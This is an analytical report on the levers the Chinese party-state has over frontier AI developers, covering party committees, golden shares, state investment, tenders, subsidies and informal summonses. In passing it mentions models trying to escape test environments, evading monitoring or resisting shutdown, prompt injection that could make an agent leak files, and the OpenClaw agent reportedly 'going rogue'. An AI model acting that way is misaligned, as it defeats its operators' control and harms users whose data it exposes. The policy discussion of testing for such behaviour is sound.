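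A charter clause is good evidence that a firm's shareholders accepted a formal role for the party, because Chinese law requires a two-thirds vote to change a charter. They may have accepted it under pressure. A property developer in Tianjin failed to get two-thirds for such a clause in January 2017, but the same proposal passed almost unanimously in May. The clause doesn't show that a board has ever changed its mind after consulting the party committee.

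The lack of a charter clause proves even less about a private firm, which may have an active party committee that its charter never mentions. Lin and Milhaupt checked the 113 state-owned firms that had adopted no clauses. Judging by public documents, only three already consulted the party committee before making decisions. They report no such check for private firms.

Their data are also old, and party clauses may well have become more common since then. In December 2019 the party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, called on private firms to set up party committees, in what Lin and Milhaupt describe as the two bodies' first such opinion. The party went further in September 2020, when it told the departments that handle its relations with outsiders to "guide" private firms in improving their governance structure (translated in CSIS's *Opinions on Strengthening the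 United Front Work of the Private Economy*).

Who holds which jobs may be a better clue to the party's influence. In a comment letter to the US securities regulator, Lin and Milhaupt argued that companies should disclose when someone has both a corporate post and a seat on the party committee. At ByteDance, one man was party secretary, chief editor and later a board member. An investor would learn more from knowing that than from a charter clause about supporting party activities.

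### Has the party absorbed the private sector?

Johnson sees party organisations as a parallel governance structure backed by the party's disciplinary apparatus, and he concludes that firms are "no longer private in any meaningful sense of the word". A more modest view is that most committees hold study sessions, recruit members and keep in touch with local officials. The party constitution gives this view some support, because running the firm is not among the eight main tasks it lists for organisations at this level. Those tasks include studying Xi's thought, training applicants and overseeing members.

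Johnson has plenty of evidence that companies do what the party wants. In August 2021 Tencent pledged 50 billion yuan to social projects one day after a speech by Xi on "common prosperity", his programme for reducing inequality. It had pledged the same amount in April, and together the two pledges exceeded its profit for the first half of the year.

It is much harder to show that party committees are why companies obey. A company that can lose an app in a day has good reason to obey even without a committee, and Johnson's essay describes several other pressures on the same companies, from data laws to antitrust investigations. If party organisations are as widespread in large technology companies as he says, there are also hardly any large firms without one to compare them with.

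The modest view probably fits the typical private firm, but it doesn't fit ByteDance after 2020. Party members there checked content as part of the company's daily work, because a regulator had told the company to put them in charge of it. This suggests that a committee becomes powerful when an agency outside the firm gives it a job, and that a committee without one will mostly hold meetings.

### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai

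ByteDance and the charter study provide little evidence about the three younger AI firms. None of them existed in 2018, when Lin and Milhaupt's data end, and Johnson's detailed case studies cover Alibaba, its affiliate Ant, and ByteDance.

Under the three-member rule, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai should all have party organisations, because companies that hire from China's best universities very likely employ at least three party members each. But the rule is not evidence that those organisations have any say over models, and a firm that runs no news app may not have arrangements like ByteDance's.

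DeepSeek's new state investors don't give its party organisation the power to decide major issues. The Company Law reserves that "leading role" for companies the state owns outright or controls, and state investors probably hold only a small share of DeepSeek. Still, Lin and Milhaupt found that private firms with more direct state ownership were more likely to adopt party clauses, and to adopt more of them, particularly clauses on appointments. If party clauses spread among AI developers, they seem more likely to appear at DeepSeek and Z.ai than at Moonshot.

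### What a committee could do about a dangerous model

Consider again the laboratory whose new model is very good at hacking, in the months before it files.

The easiest thing for the laboratory's party committee to do is pass on the leadership's priorities. The party constitution requires members to study the general secretary's major speeches, so Xi's July 2026 remarks on loss of control have presumably come up in study sessions at AI firms already. An engineer who attended one would know that Xi cares about the subject, but not which tests to run.

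A party member on the team could also report a problem, such as the model trying to break out of its test environment, to the committee, which could tell the party organisation above it. But that organisation may deal mainly with party building or online content, and someone there would have to realise that the report mattered and find an expert to read it. The committee's secretary may also be a company executive, as at ByteDance, and may have his own reasons to want the launch to go ahead. The party could discipline him, with penalties from a warning to expulsion, but only if he had broken a rule. It could not directly discipline managers who were not members.

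Influence over appointments might achieve more. The Beijing CAC got ByteDance to combine the posts of party secretary and chief editor, and a regulator could similarly press an AI developer to give a senior safety officer the power to hold back a release. The result would depend heavily on who got the job. The party constitution puts moral integrity ahead of professional competence in the selection of officials, and a loyal editor would be a poor judge of whether a model can break into a power company's network.

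ByteDance's content security committee shows what a stronger version could look like, with party members posted across the technical and product departments to block content that shouldn't be published. The company had promised 10,000 content reviewers, and firms that check content now have a national standard to apply. A version for frontier AI would need far fewer people, but they would need the skill to test a model's hacking ability and a written threshold to compare the result with. A committee with neither would have to take the developers' word that the model is safe.

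## State shareholders: golden shares and public money

Owning shares can give the party-state a vote on a private firm's board, which a party committee does not have. The party-state holds shares in AI firms in two ways. State bodies have bought 1% stakes with special rights, which investors call golden shares, in certain subsidiaries of the big internet companies. City and national funds have invested billions of yuan in companies that develop models, on much the same terms as private investors.

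### The 1% stakes

In 2013 the Communist Party proposed "special management shares", the official name for golden shares, for state media companies it was restructuring (Cheng and Lim, *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, 2025). In May 2017 the CAC told online news services to adopt such shares, according to *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), a study of company records by the corporate-data firm Sayari.

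Much of what outsiders know about the rights attached to golden shares comes from a Financial Times report that The Irish Times carried in January 2023. The report found that in 2016 China's media regulator had advised state groups buying these shares to demand at least 1% of the company, a board seat and the right to review content.

The Financial Times also saw documents on the ByteDance deal of April 2021. A fund connected to the CAC and two other state groups paid 2 million yuan (about $300,000) for 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, the group's main Chinese entity. That price would value the whole subsidiary, which held the licences for Douyin and Toutiao, at 200 million yuan, so the buyers were clearly paying for the rights attached to the stake rather than a share of the profits.

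They could nominate one of the subsidiary's three directors, and they chose Wu Shugang, who had run the CAC division that supervises online commentary. The charter gave Wu a say over business strategy, investment plans, mergers, and the choice and pay of the top three executives. The other two directors could outvote him on some of these matters, but the company could not appoint or dismiss its editor-in-chief without his approval. He could also chair the content safety committee or pick its chair, and the board had to meet whenever he proposed it.

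Wu may not have been outvoted often, because he and Zhang Fuping, ByteDance's party secretary and chief editor, held two of the board's three seats. But the documents describe Wu's powers, not how he used them.

On 4 January 2023, a vehicle of the China Internet Investment Fund, which the CAC set up, took a 1% stake in an Alibaba subsidiary, Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology. Two people involved told the Financial Times that the CAC wanted tighter control over content on Youku, a video streaming service, and UCWeb, a browser. The subsidiary also gained a director named Zhou Mo, who has the same name as a mid-level CAC official. Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* put Alibaba's entertainment arm, the part of the company concerned, at around 4% of group revenue.

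Tencent was pushing for a body from its home city of Shenzhen to be its state shareholder, according to a person close to the company. In October 2023, Sayari found a vehicle with apparent CAC ties buying into a Tencent subsidiary, Shenzhen Yayue Technology. If that was the deal under discussion, Tencent did not get the shareholder it wanted.

The rights in the Alibaba and Tencent deals are not public and may be weaker than Wu's. Angela Huyue Zhang told Global Finance that the stakes in ByteDance and in Sina, the company behind the social network Weibo, let the state veto important corporate decisions. But when a Beijing state broadcaster took 1% of a unit of Kuaishou, a rival of Douyin, Kuaishou said the broadcaster had no veto over its business.

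### Do these subsidiaries train models?

Alibaba's golden share almost certainly does not cover its AI models. The share covers video and a browser, while the Qwen models came from Alibaba Cloud, where Cheng and Lim found no state equity.

ByteDance's case is less clear. The company said the subsidiary held its Douyin and Toutiao licences and had no input into global operations, and did not mention AI models. Some of ByteDance's AI engineers may still work there, since the subsidiary was the group's main entity in China. Even if they do, Wu's strongest powers were over content on the media platforms. He could have asked about a new model when the board discussed investment plans, but he had no special right to see test results or stop a release.

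### Z.ai's public investors

Cities competed to invest in Z.ai, so the state gained a stake without having to force a golden share on the company. In March 2025 a Hangzhou city fund joined a funding round of more than 1 billion yuan, and within weeks the state-owned Huafa Group of Zhuhai added 500 million, according to The Standard's *US blacklisted Zhipu AI gets fresh funding from Chinese state firm*. The Hangzhou fund had registered capital of 10 billion yuan (TechNode, 2025), enough to make many such investments.

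When Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, it disclosed who had invested, at what price and with what rights. The table shows the main funds financed largely by local or central government.

| Fund | Main public backer | Invested before listing (million yuan) | Stake after listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haihe Fuxin Youda | Wuqing district, Tianjin | 950 | 3.57% |
| Zhongguancun Science City | Haidian district, Beijing | 500 | 1.88% |
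| Zhuhai Huafa | City of Zhuhai | 500 | 1.88% |
| Zhihui Linghang | Pudong district, Shanghai | 500 | 1.88% |
| Beijing AI industry fund | City of Beijing | 400 | 1.81% |
| Hangzhou Chengtou | City of Hangzhou | 350 | 1.31% |
| Daxing Industrial Fund | Daxing district, Beijing | 300 | 1.13% |
| High-tech Orinno | Chengdu High-tech Zone | 300 | 1.13% |
| Social Security Zhongguancun | National Social Security Fund | about 230 | 1.52% |

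These nine funds supplied about 4 billion of the 8.4 billion yuan that Z.ai raised before its listing. Most of them invested late, when the shares were expensive, so together they held only about 16% of the company. The founders and the entities they control held about 30%.

Private managers also run some of this public money. One private individual controls the general partner of the Tianjin fund, the largest fund in the table. The national pension reserve supplied 98% of the money in the last fund in the table, but the venture capital firm Legend Capital manages it. An official who wanted that fund to discuss frontier risk with Z.ai would have to persuade Legend Capital first.

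The cities seem to have wanted AI industries of their own. Chengdu aimed to create Sichuan's first major AI model, according to a Caixin article that Global Neighbours republished as *China’s Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds*. Shanghai's investment came with plans for Z.ai to put hundreds of millions of yuan into a programme for start-ups that build AI agents, according to TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment from Shanghai State-Backed Firms*. Tianjin's investment may have been conditional on Z.ai setting up a subsidiary there. Z.ai did so in October 2024, with registered capital of 950 million yuan, and the Tianjin fund invested exactly that amount two months later. No published term links the two, but the matching amounts suggest a connection.

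The amount announced for such deals is not always the amount paid. Caixin Global (2025) reported a 1 billion yuan investment in Z.ai by Shanghai state investors in July 2025. Z.ai's later disclosure shows 500 million yuan from the Pudong fund, whose backers include the state-owned Zhangjiang group, and no second payment before the listing.

### Rights that ended with the listing

As a private company, Z.ai gave its investors rights that ordinary shareholders lack. These investors could get information from the company, nominate directors, and in some circumstances make it buy back their shares. They also approved its annual budget. Z.ai called the special rights customary and described them the same way for state and private investors.

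The investors gave up these rights so that Z.ai could go public. Under an agreement of 27 June 2025, the buyback rights lapsed just before the company first applied to list, and would have resumed if the listing had failed. The other special rights ended on the day it listed, in line with the Hong Kong exchange's guidance for new applicants.

A state fund that invests in Z.ai now has the same rights as anyone else who owns the same number of shares. Z.ai's articles of association, as of June 2026, provide only for ordinary shares, with equal rights within each class. Owners of 1% can propose a resolution to the shareholders' meeting, and owners of 10% can ask for an extraordinary meeting. The nine funds could therefore have proposed a policy on frontier risk together after the listing. They could not have passed it alone, because an ordinary resolution needs more than half the votes cast,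 and writing the policy into the articles needs two-thirds.

The nine funds also have less bargaining power than before. In July 2026 Z.ai sold new shares worth HK$31.41 billion (about $4 billion), according to Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm that worked on the sale. The sale raised more than six times what the funds had invested before the listing and further reduced their percentage stakes. From 8 January 2027, a year after the listing, Z.ai's articles of association let the funds sell their pre-listing shares.

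### The national AI fund

The central government's national AI industry investment fund has 60 billion yuan, about fifteen times what the nine funds put into Z.ai. At a press conference on 19 October 2026, Wei Wei, head of MIIT's science and technology department, announced that the fund had invested in a batch of good projects. Wei named no company and gave no total, as 战投观察 (2026) pointed out in *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计*.

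That article compared the AI investments of three state-backed funds and found that their portfolios were very different. One of the three, the CAC's China Internet Investment Fund, also holds golden shares. It might therefore one day ask an AI developer for the kind of rights it got at ByteDance, but there is no public sign that it has done so.

### Is the state only a minority shareholder?

Cheng and Lim argue that Chinese AI is not simply state-run. They find that the state usually holds a minority stake and influences strategy indirectly, through board seats, golden shares and founders' political ties, while private managers run the business. They also examine subsidies and government purchasing. Their study draws on company constitutions, procurement contracts, policy documents, and press and academic reports, and looks closely at eight firms, including Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Huawei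 and the voice-recognition company iFlytek.

Their main numbers come from 15 companies that the government designated as AI "national champions". As of December 2024, the state owned 6.17% of them on average, and ten had no state equity. Without the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision, in which the state owned 41.6%, the average falls to about 3.6%.

Cheng and Lim are a little inconsistent about these companies. They mention state equity in only three in the text, but their table shows it in five, including 23.72% of Yitu, a facial-recognition firm. The main text also calls the state a non-controlling shareholder in iFlytek and the insurer Ping An, while a footnote says state-backed shareholders control both. Even if the footnote is right, the state controls only three of the 15, so their general finding about ownership still holds.

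A bigger problem is that the table leaves out golden shares in subsidiaries, because it covers only the listed parent company or, where there is none, the main operating company. Tencent therefore scores zero, although a CAC-linked vehicle has bought into one of its subsidiaries. ByteDance is not among the 15 companies, but a figure for its parent would also leave out Wu's seat. Cheng and Lim describe the board access that comes with golden shares as oversight "without direct involvement in daily operations". That doesn't fit ByteDance, where Wu could block the appointment of the person who decided every day what to take down.

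So the finding seems right for ownership and most business decisions, but wrong for content at ByteDance. The subsidiary's bylaws gave the state, with a 1% stake, direct control over content, which it cared about.

Their evidence on ordinary stakes is more useful for frontier risk. After a subsidiary of China Mobile agreed to buy 15% of iFlytek, iFlytek set up a strategic committee whose duties include advising its board on research priorities and major investments. At least one member must be a director whom the subsidiary nominates. At Ping An, the chairman of a Shenzhen state holding company sits on a similar committee, and Ping An reported adopting all the members' suggestions in 2024.

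Cheng and Lim take this as a sign that the committee has real influence. But members may have suggested only what management already wanted, and the company's statement doesn't identify who suggested what. Cheng and Lim give no example of a state director changing a board's decision on research. Still, such a committee could put a dangerous model on its agenda months before the company files it with the CAC.

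### A safety clause in an investment agreement

Suppose a city fund is about to invest 500 million yuan in a private laboratory and wants the laboratory to have the kind of frontier safety policy that Zhang and colleagues propose.

The fund could write this into the company's undertakings, the promises in an investment agreement about what the company will do after it gets the money. The company might promise to adopt a policy within six months, run the tests the policy calls for before its own engineers use a new model widely, and send the fund the results. Investors routinely ask for financial information, so asking for test results too would be a modest extension.

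In a second clause, the fund could add publishing the weights of any model that crosses a threshold in the policy to the decisions that need investors' consent. Investment agreements often list such decisions, and Z.ai's investors, for example, had to approve its budget. Together the two clauses would cover internal use and the release of weights, which the filing largely doesn't cover.

The fund would have to enforce these clauses itself, because the CAC would not be a party to the contract. The fund could refuse consent to a release, go to court or arbitration, or demand its money back if the agreement allowed a buyback after a breach. The laboratory's other investors might want the clause dropped before a big launch.

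A fund judged on its returns would have good reason to go along with them. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes a debate in China, set off by state investment, about balancing risk and innovation, but a fund manager is likely to think first of the risk of losing public money. Holding back a model could let a competitor get ahead and lower the value of the fund's shares. Demanding the money back could be worse. By the end of 2025, Z.ai had about 3.5 billion yuan left of what it had raised before listing, less than the nine state funds had put in. If all nine had demanded refunds at once over safety, they might have ruined the company.

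A city that wants a local AI industry has a further reason to be lenient, because the developer can go elsewhere. If Zhuhai had insisted on a safety clause in 2025, Hangzhou, Chengdu or Shanghai could have offered the same money without one. A central agency could fix this by requiring the clause in every investment that a public fund makes in a frontier developer, and the national AI fund could adopt it first. Someone would then have to check the test results, and a fund could hire an outside laboratory to do so.

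The golden share avoids some of these problems. Its holder at ByteDance was there to control content and had almost no money at stake, so a fall in the share price would hardly have mattered to it. A golden share can also stay in place after a company lists. Alibaba and Tencent were already listed in Hong Kong when state bodies took stakes in their subsidiaries, and the Hong Kong guidance that ended Z.ai's special rights applied to investors in the company that was going public. A golden share for safety would need to be in the subsidiary that trains the models. Its terms could copy the ByteDance bylaws almost word for word, with a head of model safety in place of the editor-in-chief.

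ByteDance presumably sold 1% of its main Chinese company for 2 million yuan because it could not risk refusing its regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A regulator with that much power could demand a safety policy without buying any shares. A shareholding would add a permanent seat on the board, and with it regular information about models still in development.

### Firms that don't need the money

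Public funds can set conditions only for companies that want their money. DeepSeek relied for its first three years on High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. DeepSeek published R1, the model that made it famous, in January 2025, before its first funding round in June 2026. A safety clause in every state investment agreement in China would not have affected that release.

Liang led the June round himself, which helped him keep control of DeepSeek, according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The round raised $7.4 billion, Dina (2026) reported in *China’s AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*, but state investors provided hardly any of it. They had a much larger part in the October round, which gave them a better chance to ask for conditions. They may have done so, but the terms are not public.

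ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent can pay for AI research out of their other businesses, so they don't need city funds. State money would matter more, mainly to younger companies, if the 2026 discussions about who may fund AI start-ups led to limits on foreign investors.

Moonshot is one of these and still raises money from outside investors. China Mobile already owns shares in it and may have some of the special rights that Z.ai's investors had. If Moonshot lists in Hong Kong in early 2027 as planned, any such rights will probably end too.

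## Government as customer and funder

Developers that need no investors still want customers, and the Chinese state buys a lot of AI. Shanghai's public complaints line (上海12345市民服务热线) sought a system for 2026 that would suggest answers to staff, draft work orders and give early warning of trouble. A public buyer can write a safety test into its tender without a new law.

Whether the request reaches the developer depends on how the buyer gets its model. *政务智能体发展研究报告* (2025), by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and Peking University, describes three ways for a government office to set up an AI agent: use a ready-made software platform, call a model through a programming interface, or commission a custom system. An integrator, a company that combines hardware, software and a model into one working system, may set up the agent without buying anything from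 the model's developer.

### What public buyers ask for

The main purchasing guidance is the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued with the state planner in October 2025. Under the guidelines, departments should use only models that have completed the filing for common tasks such as answering questions and drafting documents. This extends the filing to tools that only civil servants use, which would probably not need one otherwise. It also makes the CAC's list of filed services something like an approved-product list.

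Under the guidelines, departments should keep state secrets out of unclassified models and guard against hallucinations, for instance by having people review the answers or comparing several models. They should also defend against prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and test the whole system before launch. The tests cover the algorithms, content, functions, configuration, connected data and any vulnerabilities. The guidelines include no test of whether the model could help an attacker or resist its operators. They are a "basic reference" for departments and are not binding.

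In February 2026 Minhang, a district of Shanghai, invited bids for a platform to run large models across its offices. The tender, *闵行区大模型应用能力支撑平台建设项目* (2026), set a budget of 18.47 million yuan (roughly $2.7 million). Each of the five AI servers had to contain at least eight Chinese-made AI chips, or the bid was void. The district scored the remaining bids out of 100.

| What earned points | Maximum |
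|---|---|
| Meeting 12 key technical requirements | 24 |
| The project team and its qualifications | 15 |
| Price | 10 |
| The implementation plan | 10 |
| The software maker's research record and certificates | 10 |
| Chips that run five named models | 6 |
| Software that runs the same five models | 6 |
| Training for staff | 6 |
| Support and emergency plans | 6 |
| Past AI projects | 5 |
| The schedule | 2 |

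The plan for a model-safety module could earn one of the ten points for implementation, the same as the plan for a shared login page and portal. Frontier risk does not appear in any of the scoring criteria. The five models, all with open weights, were two from DeepSeek, two from Baidu's ERNIE family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family.

Domestic-technology rules appear in other tenders too. Putuo, another Shanghai district, barred imported products from its own 18.99 million yuan platform, *普陀区政务大模型综合管理服务平台建设项目* (2026). The Shanghai development and reform research institute specified that a 2 million yuan AI research tool be built to "XC" requirements, short for *xinchuang*, the programme to replace foreign computing technology with Chinese technology. When a public buyer lets other goods compete with Chinese ones, a national policy takes 20% off the price of the Chinese goods before scoring.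 For now, goods qualify if they are produced in China, because detailed rules on components are still to come.

After the award, the contract determines what the winner must do. The Beijing Lawyers Association's *政务领域人工智能技术合作合规指南* (2025) offers public bodies a voluntary guide and a template contract, with a blank for the base model's name and filing number. Under the guide, the contractor regularly checks the model for backdoors, keeps data processing inside mainland China, and returns or deletes the buyer's data when the contract ends. The guide covers misuse only in the sense of users breaking the law with the system, which the contractor handles by managing their accounts and cutting off offenders.

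Signed contracts can be much harsher. Cheng and Lim found that the facial-recognition firm Yitu had to hand the railway police its custom source code, keep no copy, and delete their data from its systems. Huawei, which ran cloud services for the Sichuan provincial government, faced a penalty of 30% of the contract's value if it failed to return the data and destroy all copies. If it failed to report a major security incident promptly, it would have to refund everything and pay a further 20%.

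Cheng and Lim use these contracts to dispute the common claim that Chinese AI firms advance by training on police data. A contract can't show whether a firm obeyed it, and Cheng and Lim acknowledge that informal deals may exist. But the Huawei penalties are good evidence that a public buyer can make it expensive for a firm to ignore a requirement, in this case to protect the government's data.

### Certificates that help sales

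CAICT, a think tank inside MIIT, has evaluated AI products since 2018. Participation is voluntary, but *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese bodies that resemble foreign AI safety institutes, suggests that many firms take part because they can show a good score to potential customers.

In its tender, Minhang district gave bidders two points for each of two CAICT certificates at level 4 or above. The cheapest bid got ten points for price and a bid 25% higher would get eight, so one certificate could make up for a 25% higher price. If a company bid the full budget and a rival bid 14.8 million yuan, one certificate would offset the difference of about 3.7 million yuan. If every serious bidder has both certificates, none gains an advantage from them, but a firm with neither starts four points behind.

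These two certificates rate how capable a product is and how well it supports model development. They don't rate its safety, and in this tender they covered the software that manages the models, not the models themselves.

CAICT does test safety on another platform, Fangsheng, which checks a model's output for gender bias, violence and offences against "public order and morality". It also looks for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations", which *Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests may reflect concern about loss of control. These checks are a weak test of that risk, because a model can give a modest answer about its rights and still disobey an operator when it has tools to use. CAICT's work on how well code-writing models can hack is more relevant to frontier risk. If buyers gave two points for a good result on a test like that, firms would have a commercial reason to take it. But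 a firm could leave a bad result out of its bid, so buyers would have to require bidders to submit the report.

### The OpenClaw notices

In March 2026 public buyers did act on a safety worry about OpenClaw, an AI agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. OpenClaw can clear an inbox, book a restaurant or check its user in for a flight without supervision, and it had become a craze in China within months of its launch.

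Government agencies and state-owned firms, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. According to ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report, some notices barred employees from installing it even on personal phones that used the company's network, while others only required approval first. Staff at several organisations had to tell their superiors if they had already installed it, so that it could be checked and perhaps removed. One person said that the ban extended to the families of military personnel.

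*China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (Parashuraman, 2026) reported that Bloomberg relied on unnamed people and that Reuters could not immediately confirm the notices. But officials expressed similar concerns in public. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reported that MIIT's vulnerability database had issued guidelines and that the central bank had added a warning about AI in finance.

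The worry was mainly about data and intrusion. OpenClaw can read private files, communicate with the outside world and take in text from strangers, so an attacker might plant an instruction that makes it send those files to them. A user had also reported that the agent "went rogue" and sent hundreds of messages after getting access to iMessage, which comes close to a small case of loss of control. Bloomberg's report also uses that phrase, but seems to mean the party losing control of a technology and the firms behind it. It compares this official concern to the party's earlier campaign against powerful internet companies such as Alibaba.

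The notices went out within days and needed no test or new standard. But they applied to users of the agent, and developers carried on. Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax had released their own versions, and local governments from Shenzhen to Wuxi were offering multimillion-yuan subsidies to startups that built on OpenClaw. MiniMax's shares fell a little over 1% on the day, after rising almost 640% in two months.

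The episode did lead to more systematic work. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a 90-page report on AI agents by TC260, the standards committee behind the filing test. The TC260 report identifies 11 threats and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next year or two. Most of the threats are everyday ones, such as leaked data and unauthorised use of tools, but the report also covers limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

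In July, officials had a similar worry about a foreign product's handling of data. *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) reports that they used MIIT's database to tell users to uninstall or upgrade Claude Code, alleging that some versions sent users' locations and identifiers to Anthropic without their consent.

### A safety clause in a tender

Suppose Minhang had wanted to know more about the models it was buying and had added this clause to its tender:

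> The bidder shall name every model it will install, with its version and filing number. It shall supply a report on each model, less than six months old, from a laboratory that neither the bidder nor the developer controls. The report shall state how far the model, with its refusals switched off, gets in attacking a practice network, and whether the model evades monitoring or resists shutdown when it runs as an agent. The bidder shall not install a model that exceeds the limits in the annex. A bidder that does so shall pay 20% of the contract price.

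If an integrator bids with DeepSeek-R1, it downloads the weights for free, so DeepSeek has no contract with Minhang district and receives no money from it. The integrator itself has to pay the testing laboratory. A test costing 1 million yuan would equal about 5% of Minhang's budget, and the integrator would probably add that to its price.

If R1 fails, the integrator can offer a Qwen model instead. DeepSeek loses no sale, because the integrator is the seller. R1's weights had also been public for thirteen months by the time of the tender. The clause might usefully protect the district's own computers from harmful actions by an AI agent, but it would not affect copies of R1 elsewhere.

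The laboratory's report might not describe the system the district ends up using. The CAC and the state planner allow departments to train models further for specialised work such as law enforcement, and further training can change what a model will do. The district would need to have the finished system tested as well.

Minhang district also has little reason to pay for the hacking test. If a model can help criminals break into power companies, the district faces the same danger whether or not its clerks use the model to draft letters. The shutdown test is more useful to the district, particularly if it plans to let agents act on its files.

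The clause would have more force if the developer itself sold the service. The guidelines encourage arrangements in which companies build and run the systems and government pays by usage. A developer with such a contract could lose income by failing the test, and it could let a laboratory examine a new model before releasing the weights. Alibaba, which sells cloud services, probably has more of this business to lose than DeepSeek.

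Larger buyers would help too. Guangxi's regional information centre budgeted 72 million yuan in 2026 for computing power, much of it for the regional government cloud, which is almost four times Minhang's whole budget. A few dozen provincial buyers could also agree on one safety clause far more easily than thousands of local offices. The guidelines call for provinces to provide models for the governments below them, and for counties in principle not to build their own. But Minhang and Putuo each went ahead with their own platform four months after the guidelines came out, though the principle may not apply to them because Shanghai's districts outrank ordinary counties. And a province that hires an integrator to install free model weights has the same problem as Minhang, even though its contract is bigger.

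### Subsidies and compute vouchers

A subsidy can go directly to a developer, even one that gives its models away. Cheng and Lim treat subsidies as a form of regulation, in which local governments pay firms to pursue the central government's goals. Each local government supports the industries that suit its area. Guizhou, a cool province with plenty of hydropower, used cheap electricity and land to attract data centres from Tencent and Alibaba Cloud. Shandong, an old manufacturing province, supports humanoid robots. Shenzhen has set aside up to 500 million yuan a year for developing and training AI models, and up to 100 million more to help pay for their use.

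Some governments also issue compute vouchers, which cover part of what a firm pays to rent computing power. Guizhou published rules for its vouchers in February 2024. A government could attach a safety condition to a voucher unusually early, because a developer rents computing power before the model exists. It could pay half the subsidy when training starts and the rest after seeing the results of agreed tests.

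That might work on a small laboratory but not on a developer that doesn't need the money, and the same is true of state investment. Shenzhen's 500 million yuan is less than half a percent of what DeepSeek raised in October 2026.

Local officials would also have to want the condition. Their promotion depends partly on growth and technological progress in their area, and Cheng and Lim found that some relax rules to attract firms. Wuhan let Baidu run fully driverless taxis in 2022, before any national law settled who was liable for an accident. Baidu had more than 400 there by 2024, when one collided with a pedestrian and the accident drew new scrutiny of Baidu's safety procedures.

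In Cheng and Lim's examples, subsidies affected where firms built and which products they worked on, and each firm was paid to do something it could also profit from. Cheng and Lim give no example of a subsidy that got a firm to delay a product or accept a costly limit, so they offer only weak evidence that a city could pay firms to show restraint. A voucher that developers could spend only on safety testing would require less of them. The city would pay for the test and could ask to see the results in return.

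## Informal guidance: summonses, exam shutdowns and chip purchases

Officials can also change what a firm does by summoning or telephoning its executives and saying what they want. This informal guidance requires no payment, contract clause, tender or new standard, and officials can use it at any stage of a model's development or deployment.

### The summons and the quiet word

The formal version is the *yuetan*, a summons for regulatory talks. An agency calls in a company's representatives, tells them what they are doing wrong and demands that they correct it. It often publishes a notice afterwards.

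The Cybersecurity Law allows officials who find a serious security risk in a company's network to summon the head of the company, which must then fix the problem. GMT8 Press' *Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Railway Administration jointly hold talks* reports that the CAC and the railway regulator cited this law when they told seven ticket-selling platforms not to interfere with the state railway's booking system. The CAC could already use the same law to summon a laboratory whose model had tried to break out of its test environment, since that is arguably a serious security risk in the laboratory's network.

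Summonses are routine. According to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026), the CAC's local branches summoned representatives of 5,811 websites and platforms in 2025, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators, or about one fine for every eleven summonses.

Agencies can also steer business decisions privately, through a meeting, call or letter they don't announce. This guidance has no legal basis of its own, so there is no order for the company to appeal or outsiders to read. People often call it "window guidance". Tom's Hardware's *China weighs import limits on Nvidia's H200 after US export rules relaxed* uses the term for unpublished limits on chip purchases. The commerce ministry also held meetings in 2026 about restricting advanced models.

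Firms comply with informal guidance partly because they nearly always want something from the state. A developer that refuses a CAC request may be waiting for the same agency to accept a chatbot filing. Moonshot hopes to list its shares, and Alibaba wants permission to import chips.

They also know that fines could follow. In April 2026 the market regulator fined seven e-commerce platforms 3.6 billion yuan over food safety, and their legal representatives another 19.7 million yuan, according to *China regulatory update* (2026) by CMS, an international law firm. During the 2020 to 2021 campaign against internet platforms, regulators summoned 34 companies days after fining Alibaba $2.8 billion. They gave the companies a month to fix anti-competitive practices and publicly pledge to follow the rules, according to the Financial Times article *China tech groups given a month to fix antitrust practices*.

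Companies tend to agree with regulators at once, at least in public. When the CAC took action against ByteDance's Toutiao over content in September 2025, Toutiao said it welcomed the step and promised a task force, according to Insurance Journal's *Chinese Regulator Summons ByteDance, Alibaba’s Platforms Over Content Violations* (2025). The CAC also acted against Alibaba's browser, UCWeb. The state has golden shares covering both businesses and seats on their boards, but the CAC evidently still saw a need to reprimand them publicly.

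### Seven platforms, February 2026

On Friday 13 February 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation called in Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, JD.com, Meituan, ByteDance's Douyin and Taobao Shangou, Alibaba's quick-delivery service. It published a statement the next day. Cheng (2026) reported in *Market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions, cutthroat competition* that the regulator told the firms to obey the laws on unfair competition, prices, consumer rights and e-commerce, tighten their internal compliance, and end "cutthroat competition".

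It is unclear whether the meeting was about AI. In the weeks before the Lunar New Year, the big firms were paying people to try their chatbots. Alibaba had announced 3 billion yuan in rewards through its Qwen app, Tencent 1 billion for Yuanbao and Baidu 500 million, according to Asia Society. CMS, a law firm, infers that the meeting "may have been related" to these giveaways. Baidu's presence supports this inference, since Baidu is not a major shopping or delivery platform. But *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (Bao, 2026) reports that JD.com and Meituan had already been summoned twice in 2025 over food delivery. The regulator may simply have been widening that campaign, and neither Cheng nor Bao mentions AI.

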